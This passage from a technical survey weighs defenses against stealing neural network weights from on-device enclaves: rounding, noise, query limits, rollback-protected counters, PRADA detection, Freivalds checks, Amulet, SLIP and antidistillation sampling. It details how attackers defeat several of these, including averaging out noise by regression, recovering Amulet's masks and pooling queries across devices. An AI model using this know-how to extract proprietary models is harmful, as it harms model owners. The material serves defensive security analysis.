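With 512 inputs, this equation has 513 unknowns and an arbitrary scale, so 512 suitable boundary points determine it. For ten classes, the attacker needs nine such equations, or 4,608 boundary points, plus a few more to put the nine on the same scale. At 20 queries per point, the attack takes about 92,000 queries, compared with 513 if the enclave returned logits. Even at the 7.67 calls per second that Zhang and colleagues measured for a whole ResNet-18 in an enclave, the queries would take less than four hours.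 The recovered layer gives the same label as the original on nearly every input.

Hidden ReLU layers make recovery much harder. At 1,000 calls per second, the 5.3 billion queries that Ito and colleagues used would take two months, and 106 billion would take more than three years. But the first hidden layer is the easiest to recover. Chen and colleagues recovered the unsigned weights of a first layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons in about 21 million queries, which would take about six hours at the same speed. An attacker who can write directly to a segment's input may therefore be able to recover the segment if it is short and its input is narrow.

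Returning only labels is much less effective against someone who just wants a working copy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, fewer than 500 labels were enough to make a fairly accurate copy of a ResNet-18 with its last layer hidden.

### Why a middle segment cannot return labels

The exposed layers after a middle segment take its full activation vector as input, and the device's owner can read that vector. The owner can therefore attack the segment with methods that use numerical outputs, which take much less work than label-only methods, even if the model returns only a label.

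To benefit from label-only answers, the designer would have to shield every layer from the first hidden one to the output. A design like SOLID, which hides the first layers, would need the whole model in the enclave.

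## Rounding outputs and adding noise

A shielded segment in the middle of a model has to return a full activation vector, but the enclave can first round the vector's entries or add random noise to them. This can stop attacks that compare tiny differences between outputs. It is much less effective against regression, which averages out the errors over many boundary pairs. None of the experiments in this section attacked a real enclave, and most simulated limited precision in software.

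### How noise averages out

Suppose the segment is one linear layer with d inputs, and the enclave adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each output. The attacker sends n inputs whose entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. If these inputs are the columns of X, the least-squares errors in each row of weights have covariance σ²(XXᵀ)⁻¹. When n is far above d, XXᵀ is close to ns² times the identity matrix, so the typical error in each weight is

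σ/(s√n).

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and weights of about 0.016, inputs of scale 1 give outputs of scale 1. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes each output by about 10%. With 100,000 input-output pairs, an attacker can estimate each weight with an error of about 0.1/√100,000 ≈ 0.0003, or 2% of a typical weight. If the layer processes each token separately, about 900 questions of 112 tokens provide that many pairs. With ten times as much noise, the attacker would need 100 times as many pairs for the same accuracy.

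On a new input of the same scale, the errors in the copy's d weights combine to give an output error of σ√(d/n). With 100 pairs per input dimension, this error is only a tenth of the noise in the enclave's answers, so the copy is more accurate than the answers customers receive.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The errors are largest in directions where the inputs hardly vary, so they matter little on ordinary inputs.

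### Rounding to a fixed step

Rounding to the nearest multiple of Δ changes an output by at most Δ/2. If the outputs spread over many multiples of Δ, the errors behave much like random noise with a standard deviation of Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ.

An attacker who can choose inputs can measure one weight by sending s in its position and zeros elsewhere, subtracting the answer to the zero vector, and dividing by s. Both answers contain a rounding error, so the result can be off by up to Δ/s. With Δ = 0.01:

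| Method | Error with s = 1 | Error with s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight from two calls | Up to 0.01 | Up to 0.0001 |
| Regression on 100,000 varied pairs | About 0.000009 | About 0.00000009 |

For a weight of 0.016, the two-call method is nearly useless at s = 1 but accurate to within 1% at s = 100.

Regression does better because varied inputs produce outputs at different places between two rounding steps. Suppose a weight is 0.0137, the bias is zero and the attacker sends a 1 in that weight's position. The rounded output is always 0.01. The attacker then also varies another entry, whose weight is already known, to add 0, 0.001, 0.002, up to 0.009 to the output before rounding. Two of the ten rounded outputs are 0.01 and eight are 0.02, so they average 0.018. Subtracting the average addition, 0.0045, gives an estimate of 0.0135.

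Larger inputs help only when the rounding step is fixed. In 16-bit floating point, the step grows with the number, from about 0.008 near 12 to 1 near 1,200, so multiplying the input by 100 gains almost nothing.

### Limiting the size of inputs

Without a limit on inputs, an attacker can overcome any fixed amount of noise by sending larger vectors. The enclave can prevent this by clipping inputs, either forcing each entry into a range such as −4 to 4 or shrinking any vector that exceeds a maximum length. If clipping cuts the largest usable input scale s from 100 to 1, the attacker needs 10,000 times as many noisy pairs to reach the same accuracy.

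A limit on length is often stricter than a limit on entries, because a vector of length R spread over d entries has an s of R/√d. Either limit must allow the largest activations that occur in normal use, or it will damage the model's answers. A segment that begins with normalization already limits length.

Clipping restricts s but leaves the attacker free to increase n, so it only works together with a limit on the number of calls.

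### Noise that stays the same for each input

An attacker could also send one input many times and average the answers. To prevent this, the enclave can compute the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same answer.

Giving repeated inputs the same noise doesn't stop regression, because different inputs still get independent noise and the formula σ/(s√n) holds without repeated inputs. An attacker who wants the true output for only one vector can send many vectors close to it and average the answers. The noise must also be new for each input, because an attacker can filter out noise drawn from a small reused set.

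### Why slope comparisons fail first

Exact ReLU extraction measures the change in slope at a critical point by comparing the output there with the outputs a short step h to either side. Independent noise of size σ in these three outputs causes an error of √6σ/h in the measured change, so h takes the place of s.

Rounding has the same effect. Suppose the enclave in the earlier two-neuron example rounds to 0.01 and the attacker takes steps of 0.001 from (1, 1):

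| Direction | Exact outputs on either side | Rounded outputs | Measured change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 12.007 and 11.999 | 12.01 and 12.00 | 10 instead of 6 |
| x₂ | 12.001 and 12.011 | 12.00 and 12.01 | 10 instead of 12 |

The neuron's two weights now appear equal in size. Steps of 0.1 would still give the right answer here, but in a larger network they would often cross another neuron's critical point. Regression and replacement training avoid this problem because they fit outputs from inputs that are far apart.

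### The precision at which ReLU attacks fail

In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja measured this on small networks. They ran the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, which uses steps of about 0.00001 or less, and a version adapted to rounding. The adapted attack widens its step until the output crosses about 64 rounding levels, which keeps the error in each slope to about 1.5%. It also checks the midpoint of the step to see whether a neuron has switched within it.

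| Bits | Rounding step | Original attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Negligible | 8 of 9 | Not tested |
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Not tested | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The test for success was lenient. A copy passed if its average error was less than half the average size of the output. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of about 0.01%, while those at 20 bits had errors of up to 10%.

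At 16 bits, the steps needed to cross enough rounding levels were usually longer than the distance to the next critical point. On a network with 80 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, the attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits but failed at 16 bits even after 31.5 million.

Noman and colleagues recommend 8 bits as a safe setting, but in a single run of their own on a network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack still produced a copy with about 11% error at 8 bits and failed only at 4 bits. The safe precision therefore depends on the network, so a designer can't rely on a value measured on a different one.

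Where the defense worked, it changed the outputs very little. Rounding to 16 bits changed them by an average of five parts per million, and rounding to 8 bits by about 0.1%.

Rounding the weights is a weaker defense than rounding the outputs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) lists high-precision weights among the conditions for exact extraction, but Noman and colleagues found that the original attack still worked when they rounded the weights to 16 bits and kept the calculations precise. The attack then recovers the rounded weights, which are the ones the model uses.

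Low precision throughout the calculation causes attackers more trouble. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, simulated networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer at three precisions. They tested only the step that recovers a neuron's weights and bias from a critical point. In networks trained on handwritten digits, with each neuron's weights scaled to length 1, the 2020 method had a median largest error of about 10⁻¹⁰ at 64 bits, 0.004 at 32 bits and 0.22 at 16 bits. The 16-bit result is useless because a typical weight is only about 0.036. Also, only about 1% of the 16-bit attempts to cross a single critical point gave usable data.

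Abad and colleagues also tried combining the changes in slope across all the outputs, which suits a shielded segment that returns a whole vector. This reduced the 32-bit error to 0.0008 with a quarter of the queries, but made no difference for the trained networks at 16 bits. Longer steps made the results worse at 32 bits, because 44% of the intervals that passed the test for staying within one linear region had crossed into another.

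These results fit the view in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that such attacks do not apply to larger convolutional models running at 16 bits, but they do not show that limited precision protects models in general. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* points out that attackers have recovered weights even from labels, which are the coarsest form of rounding.

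### A transformer block recovered at 16 bits

The strongest evidence against relying on low precision is *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026). They extracted complete blocks with attention, normalization and a feed-forward network. The attacker chose the input vectors, up to a maximum length, and saw only the block's output for the last token. Earlier equation-solving methods could not handle all of these components at once with such limited access.

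The attacker first sets the last token to zero. Every attention score is then zero, so the softmax gives each token equal weight and attention becomes an average followed by a linear map. To help recover that map, the attacker varies how many copies of one token come before the zero token. The attacker next recovers the feed-forward network, then the separate attention heads, and finally adjusts all the recovered weights together to fit the outputs of the complete block.

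The largest blocks had 256 inputs, eight attention heads and up to 1.05 million parameters. They took 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, or at most about half a million. The largest relative errors in the copies' outputs on new inputs were:

| Number format | Largest error in outputs | Largest error from rounding one number |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
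| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 0.82% | 0.39% |

In both 16-bit formats, the copy's error is only about twice what rounding a single number can cause. Each query returns 256 numbers, so the attacker has far more equations than unknowns, and fitting them all at once averages out much of the rounding error. The limit on input length did not prevent this averaging.

The result weakens the case for relying on attention to protect a hidden transformer layer, but the test blocks were artificial and had no positional encoding (the information about word order that language models add). A layer of Llama2-7B also has about 200 times as many weights as a test block. Extracting several layers at once is more sensitive to precision. A concurrent attack on small multilayer transformers, which Zheng and colleagues describe, ran the target models in 128-bit arithmetic.

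### What blurring costs the user

Noise added to a middle activation passes through every later layer, so a small error e changes the final output by about Je, where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. J shrinks some errors and enlarges others, so a designer has to measure the loss of accuracy on the actual model. Designs that return an activation from the enclave at every layer add noise each time. If later layers passed it on unchanged, independent noise from 32 layers would add up to about 5.7 (√32) times the noise from one layer.

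Many language models already run at 16 bits, so rounding their outputs to that precision does not degrade them further. It also adds no protection against an attack that works on 16-bit outputs. Any further protection requires coarser rounding or added noise beyond what the model already tolerates.

SAP-DP, the noisy design in the SOLID experiments, adds Laplace noise to the model's output. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails than normally distributed noise, but averaging independent samples reduces both at the same rate. Attacks on SAP-DP failed, but they also failed on fully hidden models without noise, so the comparison provides no evidence that the noise helped.

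Some rounding has no effect on accuracy because it doesn't change which class scores highest. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues, 2022) tested rounding to between 5 and 9 bits, applied before the softmax, on five image classifiers designed to run directly on chips. This preserved the owner's accuracy but reduced that of stolen copies by at least 15%, and by at least 40% on the hardest task for one type of network.

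The same experiment suggests an easy way around the defense. Copies trained on only the winning class were more accurate than copies trained on the truncated scores. The truncated scores still identify the winning class, so an attacker can train on that class alone.

### Text meant to mislead a student

Other defenses change a language model's text so that it makes poor training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use a small "proxy" model to stand in for the thief's student. They make a second version of the proxy with its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task. For each possible next token, they calculate

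Δ̂ = (log p_shifted − log p_proxy)/ε,

where ε is the size of the shift. Tokens with a high Δ̂ are ones that the worse version favors, so learning to produce them should push a student in the same direction. The protected model adds λΔ̂ to each token's log-probability before choosing, and a larger λ gives stronger protection at the cost of worse text.

Savani and colleagues tested this on math problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The method left the student less accurate than it was before distillation, while the teacher still scored 70%. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

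Accuracy does not measure all of the damage to the outputs. In one published example, from a setting where the teacher scored about 71%, the reasoning starts with "fiber" repeated several times and a refusal to help with sales calculations, then reaches the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also reports meaningless fragments and sudden changes of language.

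Attackers can adapt too. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found antidistillation sampling substantially less effective against a student that gives more weight to the most useful examples. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defenses also weaken when the student goes on to learn by trial and error. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), however, paraphrasing the protected text before training made the student worse.

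Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine simpler defenses. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the altered answers. These are the results without a defense and with four of the nine:

| Defense | Student, math | Student, code | Teacher's own math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
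| 30% deliberately wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defense that hurt the student much, and it hurt legitimate users even more. But none of the ten experiments tested the student before training, so how much it learned from the teacher is unknown. If it learned little, no defense could have taken much away. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, from the same family, and only an attacker who did not try to filter the answers.

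Most of these defenses have no equivalent for activations. Paraphrasing works because many sentences can express the same answer, and antidistillation sampling needs several acceptable next tokens to choose from. *DOGe* (2025), which alters a model's outputs to mislead student models, also relies on having a choice of acceptable outputs. A defender can still change an activation in certain ways without affecting the later layers' output. But if those layers are exposed, the attacker can measure a replacement's errors after them, so these changes don't affect the training loss either.

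An enclave could also use the defense of giving deliberately wrong answers, by occasionally returning a false activation. For a linear layer, an attacker could fit the weights on several small random subsets of input-output pairs, keep the fit that most other pairs agree with, and discard the false pairs. A legitimate user has no such check and would get a damaged answer whenever the enclave returned a false activation.

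An enclave that holds a language model's last layers could use antidistillation sampling if it chose the tokens itself and returned only text. It would need the results of two extra passes through the proxy for every token. The proxy in the 2025 experiments had 3 billion parameters, far more than are in the few layers the enclave would otherwise run.

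## Limiting and checking calls to the shielded segment

An enclave can refuse to answer once a device has made too many calls, or reject inputs that do not come from normal use. A limit on calls can stop attacks that need many millions of queries, but it cannot protect a single linear layer, because a few pages of ordinary text give an attacker enough boundary pairs to solve for the weights. Researchers have run two of the designs in this section, Slalom and Amulet, on real SGX hardware. The evidence for the others comes from ordinary software, proofs and calculations.

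### How many pairs ordinary use provides

Recovering a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and a bias takes 4,097 independent input-output pairs, and a language model produces one pair for every token it processes. A single prompt of about 3,000 English words, or 37 questions of 112 tokens each, may therefore be enough. If the activations do not vary in every direction, the attacker needs more text, which is easy to supply.

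A useful limit would have to count tokens instead of prompts. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a day, with 112 tokens in each question and 200 in each answer. That produces about 6,200 pairs a day, so a limit of 10,000 would rarely get in this person's way. The table shows how long attacks from the earlier sections would take under that limit:

| Target | Pairs or calls | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
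| ResNet-18 with its last layer hidden, training a replacement | Under 500 | About an hour |
| Linear layer with 4,096 inputs | 4,097 | 10 hours |
| Secret shuffle in LLaMA-3 8B, with reused noise | 14,346 | A day and a half |
| Linear layer with 512 inputs and ten classes, labels only | 92,000 | 9 days |
| Linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 10% noise | 100,000 | 10 days |
| Transformer block with 1 million weights | 500,000 | At least 7 weeks |
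| ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons | 3 million | 10 months |
| Gated block from Qwen3-0.6B | 28.5 million | 8 years |
| ResNet-18, using SEEK | 536 million | 147 years |
| ReLU network with 13,500 weights, labels only | 5.3 billion | 1,450 years |

The limit makes the last three attacks impractical for someone with one device but does little against the first five. Tightening it would not help much. The enclave would have to stop after 39 tokens a day, or about two sentences, to delay the attack on LLaMA-3 8B's shuffle for a year.

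Attackers can also combine pairs from several devices if the devices contain the same hidden weights. With 100 devices, the attack on the gated block would take a month. Combining pairs does not help against a secret that differs on each device, such as a shuffle.

Some products need much higher limits. A camera that classifies 30 images a second makes 2.6 million calls a day, so its owner could make enough calls for the attack on the 128-neuron network in just over a day.

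### Counting calls on a device the attacker owns

The enclave has to keep the count of calls itself, because the owner can change anything outside it. But an enclave loses its working memory when the device shuts down, so it must save the count to a file. Encrypting and signing the file stops the owner from editing it. The owner can still carry out a rollback attack by copying the file when the count is low and putting the copy back later. The enclave accepts the old file because its signature is valid.

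One remedy is a monotonic counter, which is implemented in hardware and can only go up. Many phones have flash storage with a small replay-protected area. The chip accepts a write to this area only if the write includes a code computed from a secret key and the current number of writes, so replaying an old write fails. Phones already use protected counters to limit guesses at the screen passcode.

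Recording every call in flash memory could wear the memory out, because a model makes far more calls than a person makes passcode guesses. The enclave can reduce writes by reserving calls in blocks. For example, it can record 1,000 calls as used, then count them off in working memory. If the device restarts, the rest of the block is lost, so the owner gains no extra calls by restarting it. A daily limit also needs a clock that the owner cannot change. With a counter alone, the enclave can enforce only a lifetime total.

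The other remedy is regular contact with a server. The enclave sends a new random number, and the server returns a signed allowance of, say, 10,000 calls that is valid only with that number. After a restart the enclave picks another number, so the owner cannot reuse an old allowance. The server also has a reliable clock and can detect that a customer has 100 devices. However, the model stops working when the device is offline for too long, and the vendor must keep the server running as long as customers use the product.

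Neither Amulet nor SLIP includes a call counter. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) mentions rate limits only as one of several ad hoc defenses against attackers who query the complete model.

Rollback can also make an enclave reuse masks that it should use only once. If the owner restored an earlier state and Slalom's enclave restarted from the same seed, the enclave could mask both x and x′ with the same r. Subtracting one masked message from the other would then give x − x′. An enclave that relies on fresh masks therefore needs protected storage or a new seed after every restart, even if it does not limit calls.

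### Detecting unnatural queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposes looking for patterns across one client's queries. Its detector measures the distance from each new image to the closest earlier image that the model put in the same class. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Attackers who make new images by shifting old ones a fixed amount produce the same few distances repeatedly.

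Once the detector has more than 100 distances, it removes outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for normally distributed data. If the statistic is below a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

On a digit classifier, the detector caught two image-shifting attacks after 120 and 130 queries, with no false alarms. Both attacks had started with 100 ordinary images, so the detector needed only 20 and 30 artificial ones to catch them. On traffic signs, it missed one of four attacks with a low threshold. A higher threshold caught all four but caused many false alarms when the queries were series of photos taken from a car approaching a sign.

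Another attack began with 5,000 random queries, and the detector flagged it only after the attack changed strategy. That many random vectors would be more than enough to solve for the linear layer with 4,096 inputs. Juuti and colleagues even used random images as an example of harmless behavior when they measured false alarms.

Juuti and colleagues did not test attackers with large collections of real photographs, such as those in the Knockoff Nets experiments. These attackers don't need artificial images, and their queries may look like any other customer's. Attackers who do use artificial images could add dummy queries to make the distances between queries look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this would take 3 to 10 extra queries for each useful one, although the simple methods they tried for creating dummies failed. Attackers can also split their queries among several accounts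 or devices.

Running the detector in an enclave would raise further problems. Its history needed up to 30 MB for 6,000 traffic-sign queries, about twice the memory available to DarkneTZ's trusted application. The history must also survive restarts, or the owner could evade detection by restarting the device before every hundredth query. A segment in the middle of a model does not assign classes, so the detector would need another way to group inputs.

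### Verifying that an activation is genuine

An enclave can also check where an activation came from. If the hidden layers follow several open ones, a genuine input is the open layers' output for a real picture. The enclave can verify the open layers' matrix products with Freivalds' check instead of running those layers again, which would defeat the purpose of leaving them outside. Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom uses the same check on the GPU's results.

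Suppose the open layer multiplies a row vector x by

```
W = | 2  1 |
    | 0  3 |
```

Before any requests arrive, the enclave picks a secret random vector s, here (5, 2), and computes Ws = (12, 6). Later the owner submits x = (4, 1) and claims that xW is (8, 7). The enclave compares two numbers:

- y·s = 8 × 5 + 7 × 2 = 54
- x·(Ws) = 4 × 12 + 1 × 6 = 54

The two numbers match, so the enclave accepts the product. If the owner changes the product to (9, 7), the first number becomes 59 and the enclave rejects it. A false product such as (10, 2) would pass, because 10 × 5 + 2 × 2 is also 54, but the owner does not know s and could find such a product only by luck. If each entry of s can take any of N values, a false product passes with a probability of at most 1/N. Slalom calculates modulo a prime of about 16.8 million, and checking with a second random vector squares the probability.

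The enclave verifies a whole chain of open layers by starting from the input image, checking each product and applying the non-linear steps itself. It stores s and Ws instead of W, which reduces the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. On real SGX hardware, Slalom with these checks but no masks processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as a model running entirely in the enclave. Converting the weights and inputs to integers, which the check requires, lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%.

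This check has the same purpose as the authenticated shares in Muse and the hidden tests in Soter and TSQP, which Saini and colleagues defeated. It can turn chosen-input access into something close to known-input access. The owner still chooses the pictures, but can no longer send the hidden layers a zero vector, a unit vector or the pair x and −x. This restriction would block Shi and Fu's method for gated blocks and make a critical-point search harder.

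Limiting and checking calls to the shielded segment hides nothing from an owner who only watches. The owner still sees every genuine input and output and can use them to solve for a linear layer.

When the hidden segment comes first, as in SOLID, the enclave can accept token IDs and look up the embedding vectors itself. An attacker could still send each of Llama2-7B's 32,000 tokens as a single-token input, which avoids most of the difficulty that attention adds to recovering the layers.

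### Amulet's masks

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not limit which inputs the attacker sends or how often, but tries to make the resulting traffic useless to the attacker. The enclave disguises all the weights once and stores them outside. After that, it handles only the input and the final answer of each request, while the GPU does everything in between.

For the first layer, the GPU holds Q₀⁻¹WQ₁, where Q₀ and Q₁ are secret random matrices that stay the same. For each request X, the enclave draws new random matrices P and T and sends the GPU P(X − T)Q₀. The GPU multiplies this by the disguised weights and adds PTWQ₁, which the enclave has prepared:

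P(X − T)WQ₁ + PTWQ₁ = PXWQ₁.

The next layer's disguise starts with Q₁⁻¹, which cancels Q₁. Because T is new each time, even an input of all zeros reaches the GPU as random numbers. At the end, the enclave removes the last masks and returns only a label. Mao and colleagues do not try to stop attackers from training a replacement model on those labels.

ReLU does not work on values mixed together by P and Q. Before each ReLU, the GPU therefore multiplies by two more matrices that swap these masks for random shuffles and positive scale factors. One of them is

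M₂ = (Q⁻¹π₂ ⊗ R₃)π₄,

where π₂ and π₄ are shuffles and R₃ contains random positive numbers. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

The GPU's owner can work out the mask from M₂. Each column of M₂ contains the products of every entry in one column of Q⁻¹ with every entry in one column of R₃. For example, the columns (2, 3) and (0.5, 0.1) give (1, 0.2, 1.5, 0.3). The first and third entries are in the ratio 2 to 3, which gives the column of Q⁻¹ up to a positive scale. The final shuffle, π₄, only changes the order of the columns. Doing this for the ReLUs before and after a layer gives the masks on both sides, which the owner can remove to get the layer's weights, up to reordering and rescaling that don't change a ReLU network's output.

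Mao and colleagues prove that the linear and non-linear steps are each secure and argue that combining them is also safe. But their proof for linear layers omits M₂ from what the owner sees. They compared the statistics of the original and disguised weights but did not test this calculation. Amulet does not protect layers between two ReLUs unless an implementation differs from the published formulas.

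On a laptop with SGX and a graphics card, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model and was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave. Preparing new masks, which the enclave can do in advance, took another 0.006 seconds per request for ResNet-18 and 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2.

### SLIP's split weights

SLIP also assumes that the attacker controls the whole device and can freely query the secure part, which may be a cloud server or an enclave. It uses singular value decomposition to write a weight matrix as a sum of components. The secure side keeps the strongest, typically 50, and the device gets the rest. Refael and colleagues found that removing fewer than ten components from certain layers in a single block could raise a language model's perplexity from about 10 to thousands.

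The two parts are W_C, on the secure side, and W_D, on the device. To get W_D a for an activation a, the secure side adds a random mask r to a, sends the sum to the device, and subtracts W_D r from the result, as Slalom does. It then adds W_C a and applies the non-linear step.

Refael and colleagues claim that the device's owner learns no more than someone who could only query the complete model. They assume in their proof that the owner follows the protocol and that the split is "safe", meaning that the exposed weights do not help anyone rebuild the model. Safety is a hypothesis, which they support with an experiment on Phi-2. Fine-tuning the exposed part on a public dataset failed to restore the model when the device did 92% to 97.5% of the computation, but restoring it became easier when less was hidden.

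The exposed weights reveal more than this test suggests. The components are at right angles to one another, and Refael and colleagues show that hiding only one is unsafe because the others determine its direction. The same reasoning applies to hiding 50. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of full rank, W_D determines the 50-dimensional spaces that contain the hidden components' input and output directions. This leaves only a 50-by-50 matrix unknown, which has 2,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the owner could see the layer's true inputs and outputs, about 50 pairs would be enough to solve for the unknown matrix.

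The masks should prevent the owner from seeing those pairs, but they cover only the activations between consecutive split layers. In the published procedure for a complete network, the device computes the input activation for a run of split layers and the secure side returns the output activation, both unmasked. This exposes any split layer that sits between two ordinary ones. The paper warns that unmasked activations could reveal the hidden weights, but its proof does not account for these messages. Splitting every layer in several consecutive blocks, as Refael and colleagues suggest, is much safer because the owner then sees pairs only for the whole run.

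*SLIP-SEC* adds Freivalds' check to catch owners who return false products. With L layers, c random vectors and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most L/pᶜ. For 70 layers, one vector and a prime of about 2.1 billion, that bound is about 1 in 31 million. The paper still assumes a safe split and reports no experiments.

It is unclear whether SLIP's masks are fresh for each request. Refael and colleagues call them one-time pads, but in their overhead estimate the server combines 50 sampled noise vectors for each layer. If those 50 vectors stayed the same between requests, an attacker could filter out the masks as Saini and colleagues did in their simulation.

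Using a new mask for every token would make SLIP require much more server computation than Refael and colleagues estimate. They put the server's share of the computation at 1.5%, but this leaves out computing W_D r, which takes as much work as the device's own multiplication. Their example splits 70 of 224 matrices, so the server would have to do about 31% of the model's matrix multiplication in advance.

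The delay is also larger than they report. They calculated, but did not measure, a delay of 222 milliseconds for a 32-token input, including 71 for sending data. With a network delay of 35 milliseconds each way, 71 milliseconds is enough for only one round trip. But the 70 split layers in their simplified model run one after another and each need a round trip, which takes about 4.9 seconds in total. Putting the secure part in an enclave on the device would avoid most of this delay, but the enclave would then have to prepare the masks itself or get them from a server.
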